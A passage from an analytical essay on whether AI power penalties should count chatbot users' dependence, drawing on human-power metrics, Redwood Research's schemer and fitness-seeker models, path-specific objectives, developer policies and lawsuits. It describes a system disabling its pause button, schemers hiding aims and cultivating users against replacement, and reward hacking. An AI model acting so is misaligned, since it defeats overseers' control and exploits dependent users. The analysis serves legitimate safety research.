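A designer could also measure the power of the system's users. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an AI system should aim to preserve and increase human power, and build a measure of that power in several steps.

They start with one person and one possible goal. The person's capability *C* is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the chance of reaching the goal later, reduced by a discount factor for every step of delay. The next step combines all the goals the person might have:

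*I = log₂ Σ C^ζ*

*I* is the person's individual power, measured in bits. Someone who can reliably attain any one of 64 goals has 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64, and each further bit doubles the number of goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals the person can reliably attain. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred value of 2, a choice between two certain goals gives 1 bit. Four goals that each have a 50% chance of success give 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

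They then combine individuals into a measure of everyone's present power:

*P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)*

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the measure gives to the least powerful. If two people have 6 bits of power each and ξ is 1, *P* is 5. If a new service then raises one of them to 8 bits and lowers the other to 5, their average power rises from 6 to 6.5, but *P* falls to about 4.8.

The last step looks ahead:

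*L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]*

The sum runs over future moments *t*, and E is the average over the ways the future might go. The discount factor γ gives later moments less weight, η (eta) gives moments of low power more weight, and ρ (rho) makes uncertainty count against a plan. The system then favors actions that lead to a higher *L*, but does not always choose the one that leads to the highest.

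The measure leaves out how people came to have or lack power. Heitzig and Potham make this an explicit axiom, consequentialism, under which a person's capability may depend only on the probabilities of what will happen. If two systems leave a person in the same state and will behave identically from then on, her power is the same under both, even if the systems have different goals.

But the measure does depend on how the system will behave. It estimates what people could achieve given the system's actual policy, whereas Turner and colleagues' formula estimates what the system could achieve under policies it may never adopt. If the planning chatbot will exploit the man's attachment and the habitual one will not, he has less power with the planning chatbot. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the proposal, also takes into account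 some actions the system may never take. In that version, the system assumes that people plan for the worst action it has not ruled out, which gives it a reason to promise in advance not to exploit them.

A measure of human power can also miss growth in the system's own power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system might empower people and inadvertently empower itself even more, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. They think it's debatable whether this is a problem as long as people gain power too. For Kulveit and colleagues, though, it could be an early stage of relative disempowerment.

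### The pause button

Heitzig and Potham show how dependence can make even a well-meaning system resist being switched off. In their toy model, a person has *y* bits of power while the system is running and only *x* bits while it is paused. The system can enable or disable a pause button.

A working button gives the person one extra bit, because she can now pursue each of her other goals with the system either running or paused. But at each step there is a probability *p* that she pauses it and has to get by on less. When *x* and *y* are large, the system prefers a working pause button to none only if:

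*p × γ × (y − x) < 1*

The left-hand side is roughly the power she can expect to lose by pausing, and the right-hand side is the one bit that the button is worth to her. Once the expected loss exceeds one bit, the system disables the button.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a loss of 10 bits, the system keeps the button only while the chance of a pause is below about 10%. With a loss of 50 bits, the limit is about 2%. These losses are enormous, since even 10 bits divides the number of goals a person can attain by 1,024. Heitzig and Potham also simulated a person who falls from 100 bits to 90, and found a limit of about 9%, close to the 10% that the rule gives.

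The rule is an approximation and probably too optimistic about the button. Its derivation raises the number of bits to a power, but the paper earlier defines the measure as exponential in bits. If the calculation uses the exponential form and sets the product of ξ and η to 1, the limit for a 10-bit loss falls from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 1,000. The published rule is a good guide only when that product is close to zero. In both versions, a larger loss makes the system less willing to be paused.

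In this model, the system disables the button because someone would be worse off without its help, not because it wants to survive. For most settings, it also disables a button that would destroy it and make that loss permanent. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behavior is undesirable, since the system resists only when this preserves human power by its own measure. The person who pressed the button might disagree, particularly if the system's own behavior had made her so reliant on it.

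The pause-button model describes a hypothetical system that plans around human power, which the habitual chatbot does not do. But people can do the same calculation themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organization may keep the legal right and the physical means to shut down an AI system but find doing so very hard because it has no workable alternative. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, staff who retain their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. In the model, all of these raise *x*, the power people have while the system is off.

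### Does this penalize usefulness?

People depend on things that work well, so a penalty on dependence may look like a penalty on being useful. To see how far this is true, consider a made-up user whose power changes as follows:

| Situation | Power in bits | Goals she can reliably attain |
|---|---|---|
| Before she uses the system | 6 | 64 |
| While she uses it | 8 | 256 |
| After she loses it | 5 | 32 |

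The system gives her 2 extra bits while she has it, but it also erodes her own abilities by 1 bit, from 6 to 5. If she loses access, she falls by 3 bits, from 8 to 5.

Erosion is the best guide to harm, and penalizing it would not penalize useful tools. If a system took her from 6 bits to 8 and back to 6, it would have caused no erosion. But erosion is also zero for the housebound man, however much he would do to keep his chatbot.

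The loss on withdrawal captures his case better. It is the closest of the three numbers to Emerson's idea of dependence, and so to the power that a penalty is supposed to measure. Its drawback is that it includes the benefit. In the example, the system gave her 2 of the 3 bits she would lose.

That is less damaging than it sounds, because a penalty lowers a system's score without forbidding dependence. Suppose a system scores 1 point for each bit of gain and loses 0.5 points for each bit its user would lose on withdrawal. The system in the table scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A system that is just as useful but causes no erosion scores 2 − 1 = 1. One that also teaches her something, so that she keeps 7 bits afterward, scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. All three are equally helpful while she uses them, and the penalty gives the highest score to the one that leaves her most capable.

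The objection does have force against a heavy penalty. If the penalty were more than 1 point for each bit of loss, even the system that causes no erosion would score below zero, and a designer would score higher by offering nothing. The first view therefore works best with a moderate penalty, and someone has to choose what counts as moderate.

Maximizing human power can favor dependence, so it would not solve the problem alone. On a plain average, the user in the table is better off with the system unless she expects to be without access to it for more than two-thirds of the time after she starts using it. If low points count more heavily, as in Heitzig and Potham's measure with ξ and η both equal to 1, the limit drops to three-sevenths, or about 43%. A system that predicted it would remain available would accept the erosion in either case, so Heitzig and Potham suggest an adjustment that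 makes it plan for its own failure.

On Emerson's definition, people depend on something when they value it and cannot get it elsewhere, which gives another way to separate usefulness from dependence. A developer can make its product easier to replace without making it less valuable, for example by letting users take their conversation history to a competitor. This works better for practical dependence than for attachment, since the #Keep4o protesters had a newer model available and many did not want it.

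### The model's power or the company's

The company that runs the chatbot could also use the influence over the 140 users, which the example has so far treated as the chatbot's own. The company could instruct the chatbot to ask users to sign a petition or buy an upgrade. The chatbot could make its own requests only until the company noticed and stopped it.

Lukes, in disagreement with Hayward, reserves the word "power" for individuals or groups who could have acted otherwise and whom we can reasonably hold responsible. On his account, the company obviously holds power over dependent users, even if it never intended the dependence, because it chose the training signal and can change it. It is doubtful that a chatbot that merely repeats what training rewarded has power in this sense.

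Hayward thinks this leaves out too much. Some constraints on people's freedom come from the uncoordinated actions of many people, none of whom could have controlled the outcome. She argues that we should still analyze these constraints as relations of power if they are significant, unequal and possible to remedy. Dependence that training selects for partly fits her description, since it can come from thousands of users pressing a heart button and from engineers who were each improving a product. But the company oversees the whole process, so Lukes could usually hold someone responsible too.

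A power penalty in the chatbot's objective should focus on what the chatbot could get people to do against its developer's wishes. Protests against its retirement are the clearest example. Users' attachment to GPT-4o gave them a reason to oppose OpenAI's decision to retire it, so the attachment did not simply add to the company's power. By Emerson's equation, OpenAI's dependence on its users also gives them power over it, and the company partly gave in to their protest.

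No penalty on an AI's power limits what the company can do with its users' dependence. Even if a chatbot never asked anyone for anything, its developer could still raise the price for 200 customers who find it hard to leave.

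## Second view: penalize only influence that the system aims at

On the second view, a power penalty should count the lonely man's attachment only if the chatbot fosters it to gain something from it. The penalty would count every user who came to depend on the planning chatbot, but none who came to depend on the habitual one. The view is reconstructed from work on why AI systems might seek power and from formal definitions of intention.

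### Influence that a system will spend

Many proposals to penalize power stem from a worry about agents that have a reason to want it. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have "instrumental incentives to seek power over humans" if they had problematic objectives. A chatbot that people use out of habit could also sway many people, but it has no such incentive. A trusted weather forecaster could empty a city with one false warning, but we don't hold that power against her, because she has no reason to issue one.

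Influence that builds up by habit is also poorly targeted for any purpose. Suppose again that 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users become dependent. If the cause is habit, they are the 200 who respond most to warmth. A chatbot trying to avoid replacement would do better to befriend ten of its developer's employees. Habits also follow the training signal where a planner would not, as with the chatbot Meta trained on heart reactions, which constantly said goodbye.

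The remedies also differ. If a developer stops rewarding replies that encourage dependence, a habit of writing them should fade, but a system that was deliberately cultivating allies would look for another way to keep them. A penalty on aims would also not apply to a useful service such as a navigation app whose users can no longer read maps, unless the app had kept them from learning so that they would stay.

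### How training could produce each kind of motive

The second view needs an account of where aims come from. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offer one in their behavioral selection model. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that affects what the AI does. An example is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when it sees some. A pattern has more influence the more the AI's actions depend on it, and it gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it. To predict which patterns will drive a finished model, we can follow the effects of their actions along a chain:

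*action → reward → influence after release → long-term consequences*

The kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers described earlier belong at different points on this chain. A kludge's habits concern the action itself or other things that come before reward. A fitness-seeker pursues reward or influence after release, and a schemer pursues long-term consequences. Their behavior in training can be identical, but they would differ in what they did with an attached user:

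| Chatbot | Why it writes "I'm always glad when you come back" | What it does with the man's attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | Similar sentences scored well | Nothing in particular |
| Fitness-seeker | It expects the sentence to score well or help keep it in use | Uses it if that serves the same end |
| Schemer | It expects to need him for a goal of its own | Saves it for when it is needed |

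The second view exempts the kludge and penalizes the schemer, but the fitness-seeker is harder to classify. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, also by Mallen, describes several kinds that differ in how far ahead they look. A chatbot that wanted only a thumbs-up for its current reply would have no use for the man's attachment next month, but one that sought a single reward for a month of conversations could use it. So could a chatbot that wanted above all to stay in service, because returning users help a model win A/B tests and attached users may protest its retirement. The second view should therefore count dependence that a chatbot fosters to earn a month-long reward or avoid replacement, but not dependence that it causes while seeking a thumbs-up for its current reply.

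The model doesn't settle which motive training will produce. Habits are fast because they skip the reasoning about rewards, and they may be enough for a chatbot trained on a few fixed signals. Varied training favors motives that apply everywhere, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* makes this intuition more formal. Training might also produce schemers, because a great many different long-term goals would lead a system to seek good scores. Mallen also warns that the model leaves out reflection, which might shape an AI's motives more than training does.

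Mallen considers schemers far more dangerous than fitness-seekers. A fitness-seeker will probably behave after release much as it did in training, and its wants are more limited in scope and time. A schemer has reason to gain long-term power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal, and to hide that aim until it can succeed.

Developers might expose a reward-seeker with what Mallen calls an honest test, by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting. A pure reward-seeker takes the offer even if it knows the developer will then retrain it, while a schemer would turn it down to protect its future. Mallen suspects that systems with only rote habits are less dangerous than fitness-seekers, because the former are less ambitious and are coherent only in familiar circumstances.

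This ranking only partly supports the second view. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current AIs routinely do unintended things to score well, such as downplaying problems in their work, and considers this cause for substantial concern. Even a kludge could include a drive that leads it to seize power given the opportunity.

### Testing what an action is for

To apply the second view, a designer needs a definition of "aiming at" that doesn't rest on intuition. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent whose action affects an outcome intended to affect it if the agent would have had no reason to prefer that action had doing something else led to the same outcome.

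They illustrate this with a runaway trolley. A bystander pulls a lever to divert it from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. If that man were going to die anyway, the bystander would still pull the lever to save the five, so the man's death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back toward the five, and only hitting the man stops the trolley. If the trolley were going to hit him and stop anyway, the bystander would have no reason to pull the lever, so in this version the bystander intends the collision.

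Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define degree of blameworthiness separately, without reference to intention. It is the amount by which an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, reduced if the alternative would have been burdensome. If a warm reply leaves the man attached with probability 0.6, a plain one does so with probability 0.2, and neither is more burdensome to give, the warm reply's blameworthiness is 0.4. Someone who holds the second view can therefore agree that a chatbot acting from habit did harm, and still leave that harm out of a power penalty.

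Ward and colleagues build on this definition but revise it because it allows an agent to intend an outcome that it cannot bring about. For example, a recommender rewarded for watch time could intend that a viewer fall asleep with the app running, since that would earn it the most reward, even if it had no way to make this happen. Under the revised definition, an agent intends only outcomes that it believes its choice can affect. Intended outcomes also include the means to an end. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, even if its only goal is to fetch coffee.

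### Reply, reliance and reward

A small diagram shows how this applies to chatbots. Suppose first that training rewards each reply for the approval it gets:

*reply → approval → reward*

*reply → user's reliance*

The reply affects the man's reliance, but no arrow leads from his reliance to the reward. An attached man may well approve of later replies too, but this kind of training credits each reply only with its own approval. Now suppose that training rewards a reply if he is still using the chatbot next month:

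*reply → usefulness → return next month → reward*

*reply → user's reliance → return next month → reward*

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as having an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can change its expected reward by using its decision to influence that variable. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. Next-month training therefore allows an incentive to control the man's reliance, but single-reply training does not, however much reliance the replies cause. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

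Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. As in the earlier toy example, users approve of the warm reply 12% of the time and of the plain one 10%. For next-month training, let

*chance of return = 0.2 + 0.4 × usefulness + 0.3 × reliance*

The warm reply has a usefulness of 0.5 and leads to a reliance of 0.6. The plain reply is more useful, at 0.7, but leads to a reliance of only 0.2.

| What training rewards | Warm reply | Plain reply | Plain reply, if it led to as much reliance as the warm one |
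|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of this reply | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Return next month | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

A chatbot that always chose the higher-scoring reply would write the warm one in both cases. The last column applies the test for intention. When the score depends on approval, adding extra reliance to the plain reply doesn't help it, so the man's reliance is a side effect. When the score depends on his return, the extra reliance would make the plain reply the better choice, so the chatbot wrote the warm one for the sake of the reliance.

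The test assumes a chatbot that works out which reply scores best, but a real one trained on whether users return the next month might only have picked up a habit. Ward and colleagues discuss a parallel from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed a coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was not its reason for acting, even though that was what had earned it rewards in training. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course to get them.

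Under the second view, a penalty could therefore apply either wherever the training signal creates an incentive to control reliance, or only where the finished chatbot intends to control it. The first version has a big practical advantage, because a designer can check the signal without examining the model. But it would also penalize a chatbot that learned a mindless habit from next-month rewards, the kind of chatbot the view was meant to spare.

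A/B tests are a further complication, because Meta's developers used them to favor versions that people came back to. A version's habits thus affected its release through any reliance they caused. The developer made the decision at the start of this causal path, so the chatbot itself had an incentive to cause reliance only if it cared about being released.

### Removing the incentive

A designer who finds an unwanted incentive can redesign the reward. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender that is rewarded for clicks and might therefore make its users' opinions more extreme, and so more predictable. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. The recommender then earns no extra reward for changing those preferences, but it is still rewarded for showing people what they like. A chatbot's developer could similarly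 reward a reply according to whether a user would have come back if he had not grown reliant on the chatbot.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, the designer holds the delicate part at the value it would have had under some default behavior.

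In the example, the designer would hold reliance at 0.2, its level after a plain reply. The warm reply's score then falls from 0.58 to 0.46, while the plain reply stays at 0.54 and wins. The same result can be written as a penalty:

*score = reward − λ × (reward gained through reliance)*

The warm reply gained 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.12 through reliance, so setting λ to 1 reproduces the path-specific score. Under single-reply training the penalty is zero, so the chatbot keeps writing the warm reply and the man grows just as attached. Attainable utility preservation would penalize any power the chatbot gained from his attachment.

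Farquhar and colleagues accept this consequence. Their method removes the system's incentive to change a person's state, but does not prevent that state from changing. They showed this by simulating a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. When they treated users' preferences as delicate, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. The drift still continued, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some.

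Farquhar and colleagues did not treat users' loyalty as delicate, because they assumed it is fine to build loyalty by giving good service, so their method left loyalty to change as fast as before. A chatbot's designer may be worried about loyalty itself, so someone has to decide where good service ends and dependence begins. The designer would also need to estimate the man's reliance and predict how it would have developed under other replies. Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states are hard to observe, and that experiments alone generally cannot identify these path-specific effects over several steps.

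The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is what they call stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people meet influences from many directions. A lonely man's attachment to a chatbot that is his only regular company seems much less stable. If the replies he likes best also isolate him, the chatbot could do him a lot of harm without any incentive to.

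### A reserve that someone else can use

One objection follows from the first view's point that a chatbot's behavior can change faster than its users' attachment. A later model or an operator could use the influence over 140 people in the earlier example, even if the original chatbot did not aim to build it. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from a simple simulated world. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and gets a reward of 1.

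If the person falls in for some other reason, however, the second agent takes the short path. When the researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took advantage of this. They think such flexibility is often desirable. But a chatbot that behaved the same way might exploit the man's dependence once it existed, even though it would never set out to make him dependent.

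Motives can change too. Redwood Research expects fitness-seeking goals to be unstable when an AI reflects on them. Long-term goals are more likely to prevail, even if they start out weak, because a system that cares only about its current reward has little reason to stay that way.

The best reply is to hold whoever uses the accumulated influence responsible for it. When a later model starts to build its plans around the 140 people, its influence over them becomes something it aims at, and the penalty applies to that model. The #Keep4o protests also suggest that attachment may not transfer easily to a later model. A penalty on an AI's power was never meant to restrain operators.

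This reply is weakest when the model stays the same and only its instructions change. An operator or intruder who gives the chatbot new instructions gains the trust its users already have in it, and a penalty in the training objective comes too late because training is over. If the penalty had counted the dependence during training, it would not have stopped the intruder, but there would have been fewer dependent users to exploit.

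### Rewarding concealment

Penalizing only intended influence also gives systems a reason to hide their aims. In the earlier example, a chatbot lost 0.18 points for making 200 people dependent, whatever its motive. If the penalty applied only to deliberate cultivation, a chatbot that cultivated dependence on purpose could avoid losing the full 0.18 by appearing to act out of habit. Under the first view, hiding its motive would gain it nothing, though it might still try to hide how dependent its users were.

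Redwood Research describes how this could happen without anyone wanting it. Developers notice that a model is seeking reward and train it until the warning signs disappear. The training might remove the motive, or it might leave a schemer or a model that seeks influence more patiently. Developers in a race may feel they have to choose between releasing a model they know is misaligned, training against the evidence, and falling behind.

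Defenders of the second view could answer that a path-specific objective requires no detection. If no reward ever comes through the man's reliance, a reward-seeking chatbot has no reason to cultivate it, and so nothing to conceal. This answer works well for fitness-seekers that care only about reward, but it fails for schemers, the systems that the second view is most concerned about. A schemer wants allies for a goal beyond training, so it would earn the path-specific reward like any other and still cultivate people when it judged this safe.

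Developers could instead keep their tests for aims out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a model. That weakens the pressure on models to hide their aims but does not remove it, because if a developer keeps adjusting the training until a model passes, the developer is still selecting for models that pass, whatever their motives.

### Whether a chatbot has definite aims

The third objection is that there may be no fact about what a neural network is aiming at. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on how we describe the situation. In the looped trolley case, their definition implies that the bystander intends the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each. If one variable covers both, the bystander intends the death. A description of a chatbot could likewise treat "he enjoys our talks" and "he depends on our talks"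 as one variable or two, and the choice could decide whether the penalty applies.

It can also be unclear whose aims matter. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, we can think of a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves. The character might be sincerely fond of the man while the network that produces it has some other tendency, or no aim at all.

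A model's ordinary behavior reveals little about its motives, since different motives can produce the same replies. *From personas to intentions* calls for additional evidence from inside the model and from experiments in which competing motives would lead to different behavior.

One reply is that a penalty doesn't need a complete theory of the chatbot's mind. Ward and colleagues offer a purely behavioral version of their definition, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by instructing it to get a user to say "banana" and telling it that the user would first have to say "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation toward "monkey", and once the user had said that, it moved on to "banana". By this test, it intended the means as well as the end. The researchers had given it the goal, so the demonstration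 doesn't show that it would form such plans unprompted.

Another of their examples shows how easily the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

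The lonely man's chatbot would pose the same difficulty. If someone told it that he would be back tomorrow whatever it wrote, it might drop the warm sentence because that sentence was no longer needed to bring him back, or only because the sentence would sound odd after what it had been told.

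## Third view: correct the training objective and hold the developer responsible

On the third view, the lonely man's attachment does not belong in the chatbot's power penalty. The company chose to train the chatbot on his approval or return visits, it earns money when he comes back, and it can change both the training and the business model. Supporters of this view mostly write about regulation and product design, so their case against a power penalty is reconstructed here.

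Suppose training gives a chatbot 0.3 points for each unit of reliance, because reliant users return, and a power penalty then subtracts 0.3 points for the same unit, cancelling the reward. The company could get a similar result without estimating anyone's reliance if it stopped training on return visits.

The company also sets the penalty's weight, λ. If it profits from dependence, it has a reason to set λ low, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it has done so.

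### Foreseeable harm instead of intended harm

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) put little weight on whether the company meant to make anyone dependent. They interviewed 18 adults in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. Some had given up therapy because of the cost. Diary sessions lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, and one participant told a chatbot to stop asking questions, but it still had the last word. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions instead tended to say goodbye too soon, so the harm to look for may differ between products.

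Vecchione and colleagues note that some of the features behind this reliance are deliberate, such as a warm manner, while others, such as sycophancy, may emerge from training. To decide who is responsible, they would ask whether the company recognized the tendency as foreseeable, whether it treated the tendency as a safety problem, and whether it let the gain in engagement outweigh the risk to vulnerable users. They don't think the difference between deliberate and emergent features should settle the question.

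Applying this standard means examining the company's records rather than the model's mind, since test results and staff warnings can show what a developer knew. After OpenAI's public account of the flattering GPT-4o update, no large developer can plausibly call sycophancy a surprise. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by Joanne Jang of OpenAI, acknowledges that a model's behavior reflects both design decisions and the unintended ways they generalize. A company that knows this has a reason to look for unintended behavior.

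Foreseeability alone is too broad a test, because developers can foresee that any popular product will make somebody dependent. The test also needs a standard for how much care is enough. The study cannot provide one, since its sample was small and self-selected and had no comparison group. The study is better evidence that developers can anticipate such harm than that their training causes it.

Vecchione and colleagues want companies to attend to the "dosage" of emotional conversation: how long, how often and how intensely a person uses the chatbot. Companies would also document every model change and report incidents to state attorneys general. The reports would include warning signs that appear before a crisis or dependency, the detectors' error rates, and how long it takes to hand a user over to human help. They also want chatbots to slow down when conversations become long or repetitive.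 They expect little from warnings, because their participants already knew the risks and kept using the chatbots for lack of an alternative. Correcting the training signal would also leave the lonely man without anyone else to talk to.

### Rewarding what happens after the conversation

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be fine on its own, but weeks of them can let the user put off looking honestly at the situation.

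Effects on a user's well-being, like return visits, appear late and are hard to trace to any one reply. Anderson and colleagues describe three remedies, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. The second is to train another model to predict the outcome of a conversation before it ends. The third is to follow people over time and prefer the conversations that left them with less regret.

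The prediction model can feed into training through a technique called potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus to the reward for each reply:

*bonus = γ × Φ(after the reply) − Φ(before the reply)*

Φ (phi) is the predicted outcome and γ is a discount factor. If a clinging reply lowers the man's predicted outcome from 0.50 to 0.45, and γ is 1, the reply loses 0.05 points immediately, long before anyone knows how he fared. Over a whole conversation the bonuses add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the chatbot gains nothing by making his prospects worse and then repairing them. Pinterest also rewards its recommender for signs of a later outcome, in its case a return visit. The formula works for either goal, so someone still has to define well-being.

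Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring it through voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers would also test whether repeated conversations increase regret or deepen reliance, rerun those tests after each major update, and disclose what each mode optimizes. Anderson and colleagues largely agree with critics who might object that follow-up data are sparse, biased and intrusive, but reply that engagement measures already shape people's lives without any audit. To avoid paternalism, they would let users choose how much the chatbot challenges them and overrule it when it does.

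The proposal's weak point as a remedy for dependence is that users must opt in. Anderson and colleagues would not change the default mode, since immediate preference is a reasonable goal for coding or summarizing. But users who enjoy flattery have little reason to switch on a mode that disagrees with them.

### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, models must not pursue goals of their own, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or revenue for OpenAI. This rule resembles the second view, since it rules out cultivating users as allies. Models also may not enter into any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". This rule resembles the first view, since it applies whatever the model's aim. Neither users nor the businesses that build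 on OpenAI's models can override these rules.

One of the Spec's examples is a user who feels lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the chatbot offers to talk about whatever is on his mind. It is forbidden to say that talking to him makes it happy. "I'm always glad when you come back" is uncomfortably close to the forbidden reply.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also says it intends its training to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". What this rules out depends largely on who decides which time is beneficial. The company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec and that training can accidentally teach them to break it.

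In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character the company wants its models to have. It says Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that is against a person's genuine interest. The test is whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection, so someone who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming may rely on Claude to write it. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping the person find support elsewhere.

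According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, clinicians helped OpenAI define unhealthy attachment, and the company trained its model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update cut undesired replies by 65% to 80% across several sensitive topics. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, its automated graders scored the new version of GPT-5 as 97% compliant with the desired behavior, up from 50% for the previous version.

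These numbers support the claim that a developer can change such habits quickly when it tries. But the test grades replies against OpenAI's own definition and doesn't measure whether anyone became less dependent. A person could become more reliant through a hundred replies that each pass, which is why both Vecchione's and Anderson's teams want tests that follow people over time.

### How the law treats harm without intent

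Courts have long held people responsible for harm they did not intend. Under the law of negligence, a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and that failure caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost a company $5 million to stop rewarding return visits, and this would spare one in 10,000 of its 10 million users a harm worth $20,000 each. The expected loss is 1,000 × $20,000, or $20 million, so the company is negligent if it keeps the reward. Judges and juries rarely have such numbers, but the reasoning leaves out motive in the same way as the first view's penalty.

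Strict product liability goes further, because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. A/B tests may make this easier to prove for chatbots than for most products, since the company has already built and measured the alternative. In Meta's experiment, for example, the version with no reward for hearts was also the most helpful. The European Union's revised product liability directive explicitly covers software and medically recognized psychological harm, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

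The EU's AI Act also prohibits some manipulation outright. Under Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, companies may not sell or use a system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require a manipulative technique, but it does require distorted behavior and actual or likely significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

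The word "effect" means that regulators don't have to prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's behavior. "Purposefully" seems to require intent, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, so a habit-forming chatbot could in principle fall under the ban. The lonely man's case probably doesn't meet the other conditions, because he can still make an informed decision to open the app, it is unclear whether he suffers significant harm, and loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities.

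### Claims in American courts

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. Its legal grounds include negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Negligence and strict liability do not require intent, but Florida alleges it anyway. According to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, the complaint portrays ChatGPT as a product that OpenAI deliberately designed to foster emotional dependence, and as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" built to maximize engagement and subscriptions.

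Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. They argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of fostering dangerous emotional dependencies (The News International, *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. The states call the harms foreseeable (Associated Press, in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026), and foreseeability is the standard that Vecchione and colleagues propose.

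These are all allegations. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* notes that the company has denied wrongdoing in similar cases. The states' evidence may also be out of date. Fortune points out that every incident in the October suits might predate ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections that OpenAI introduced in August. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

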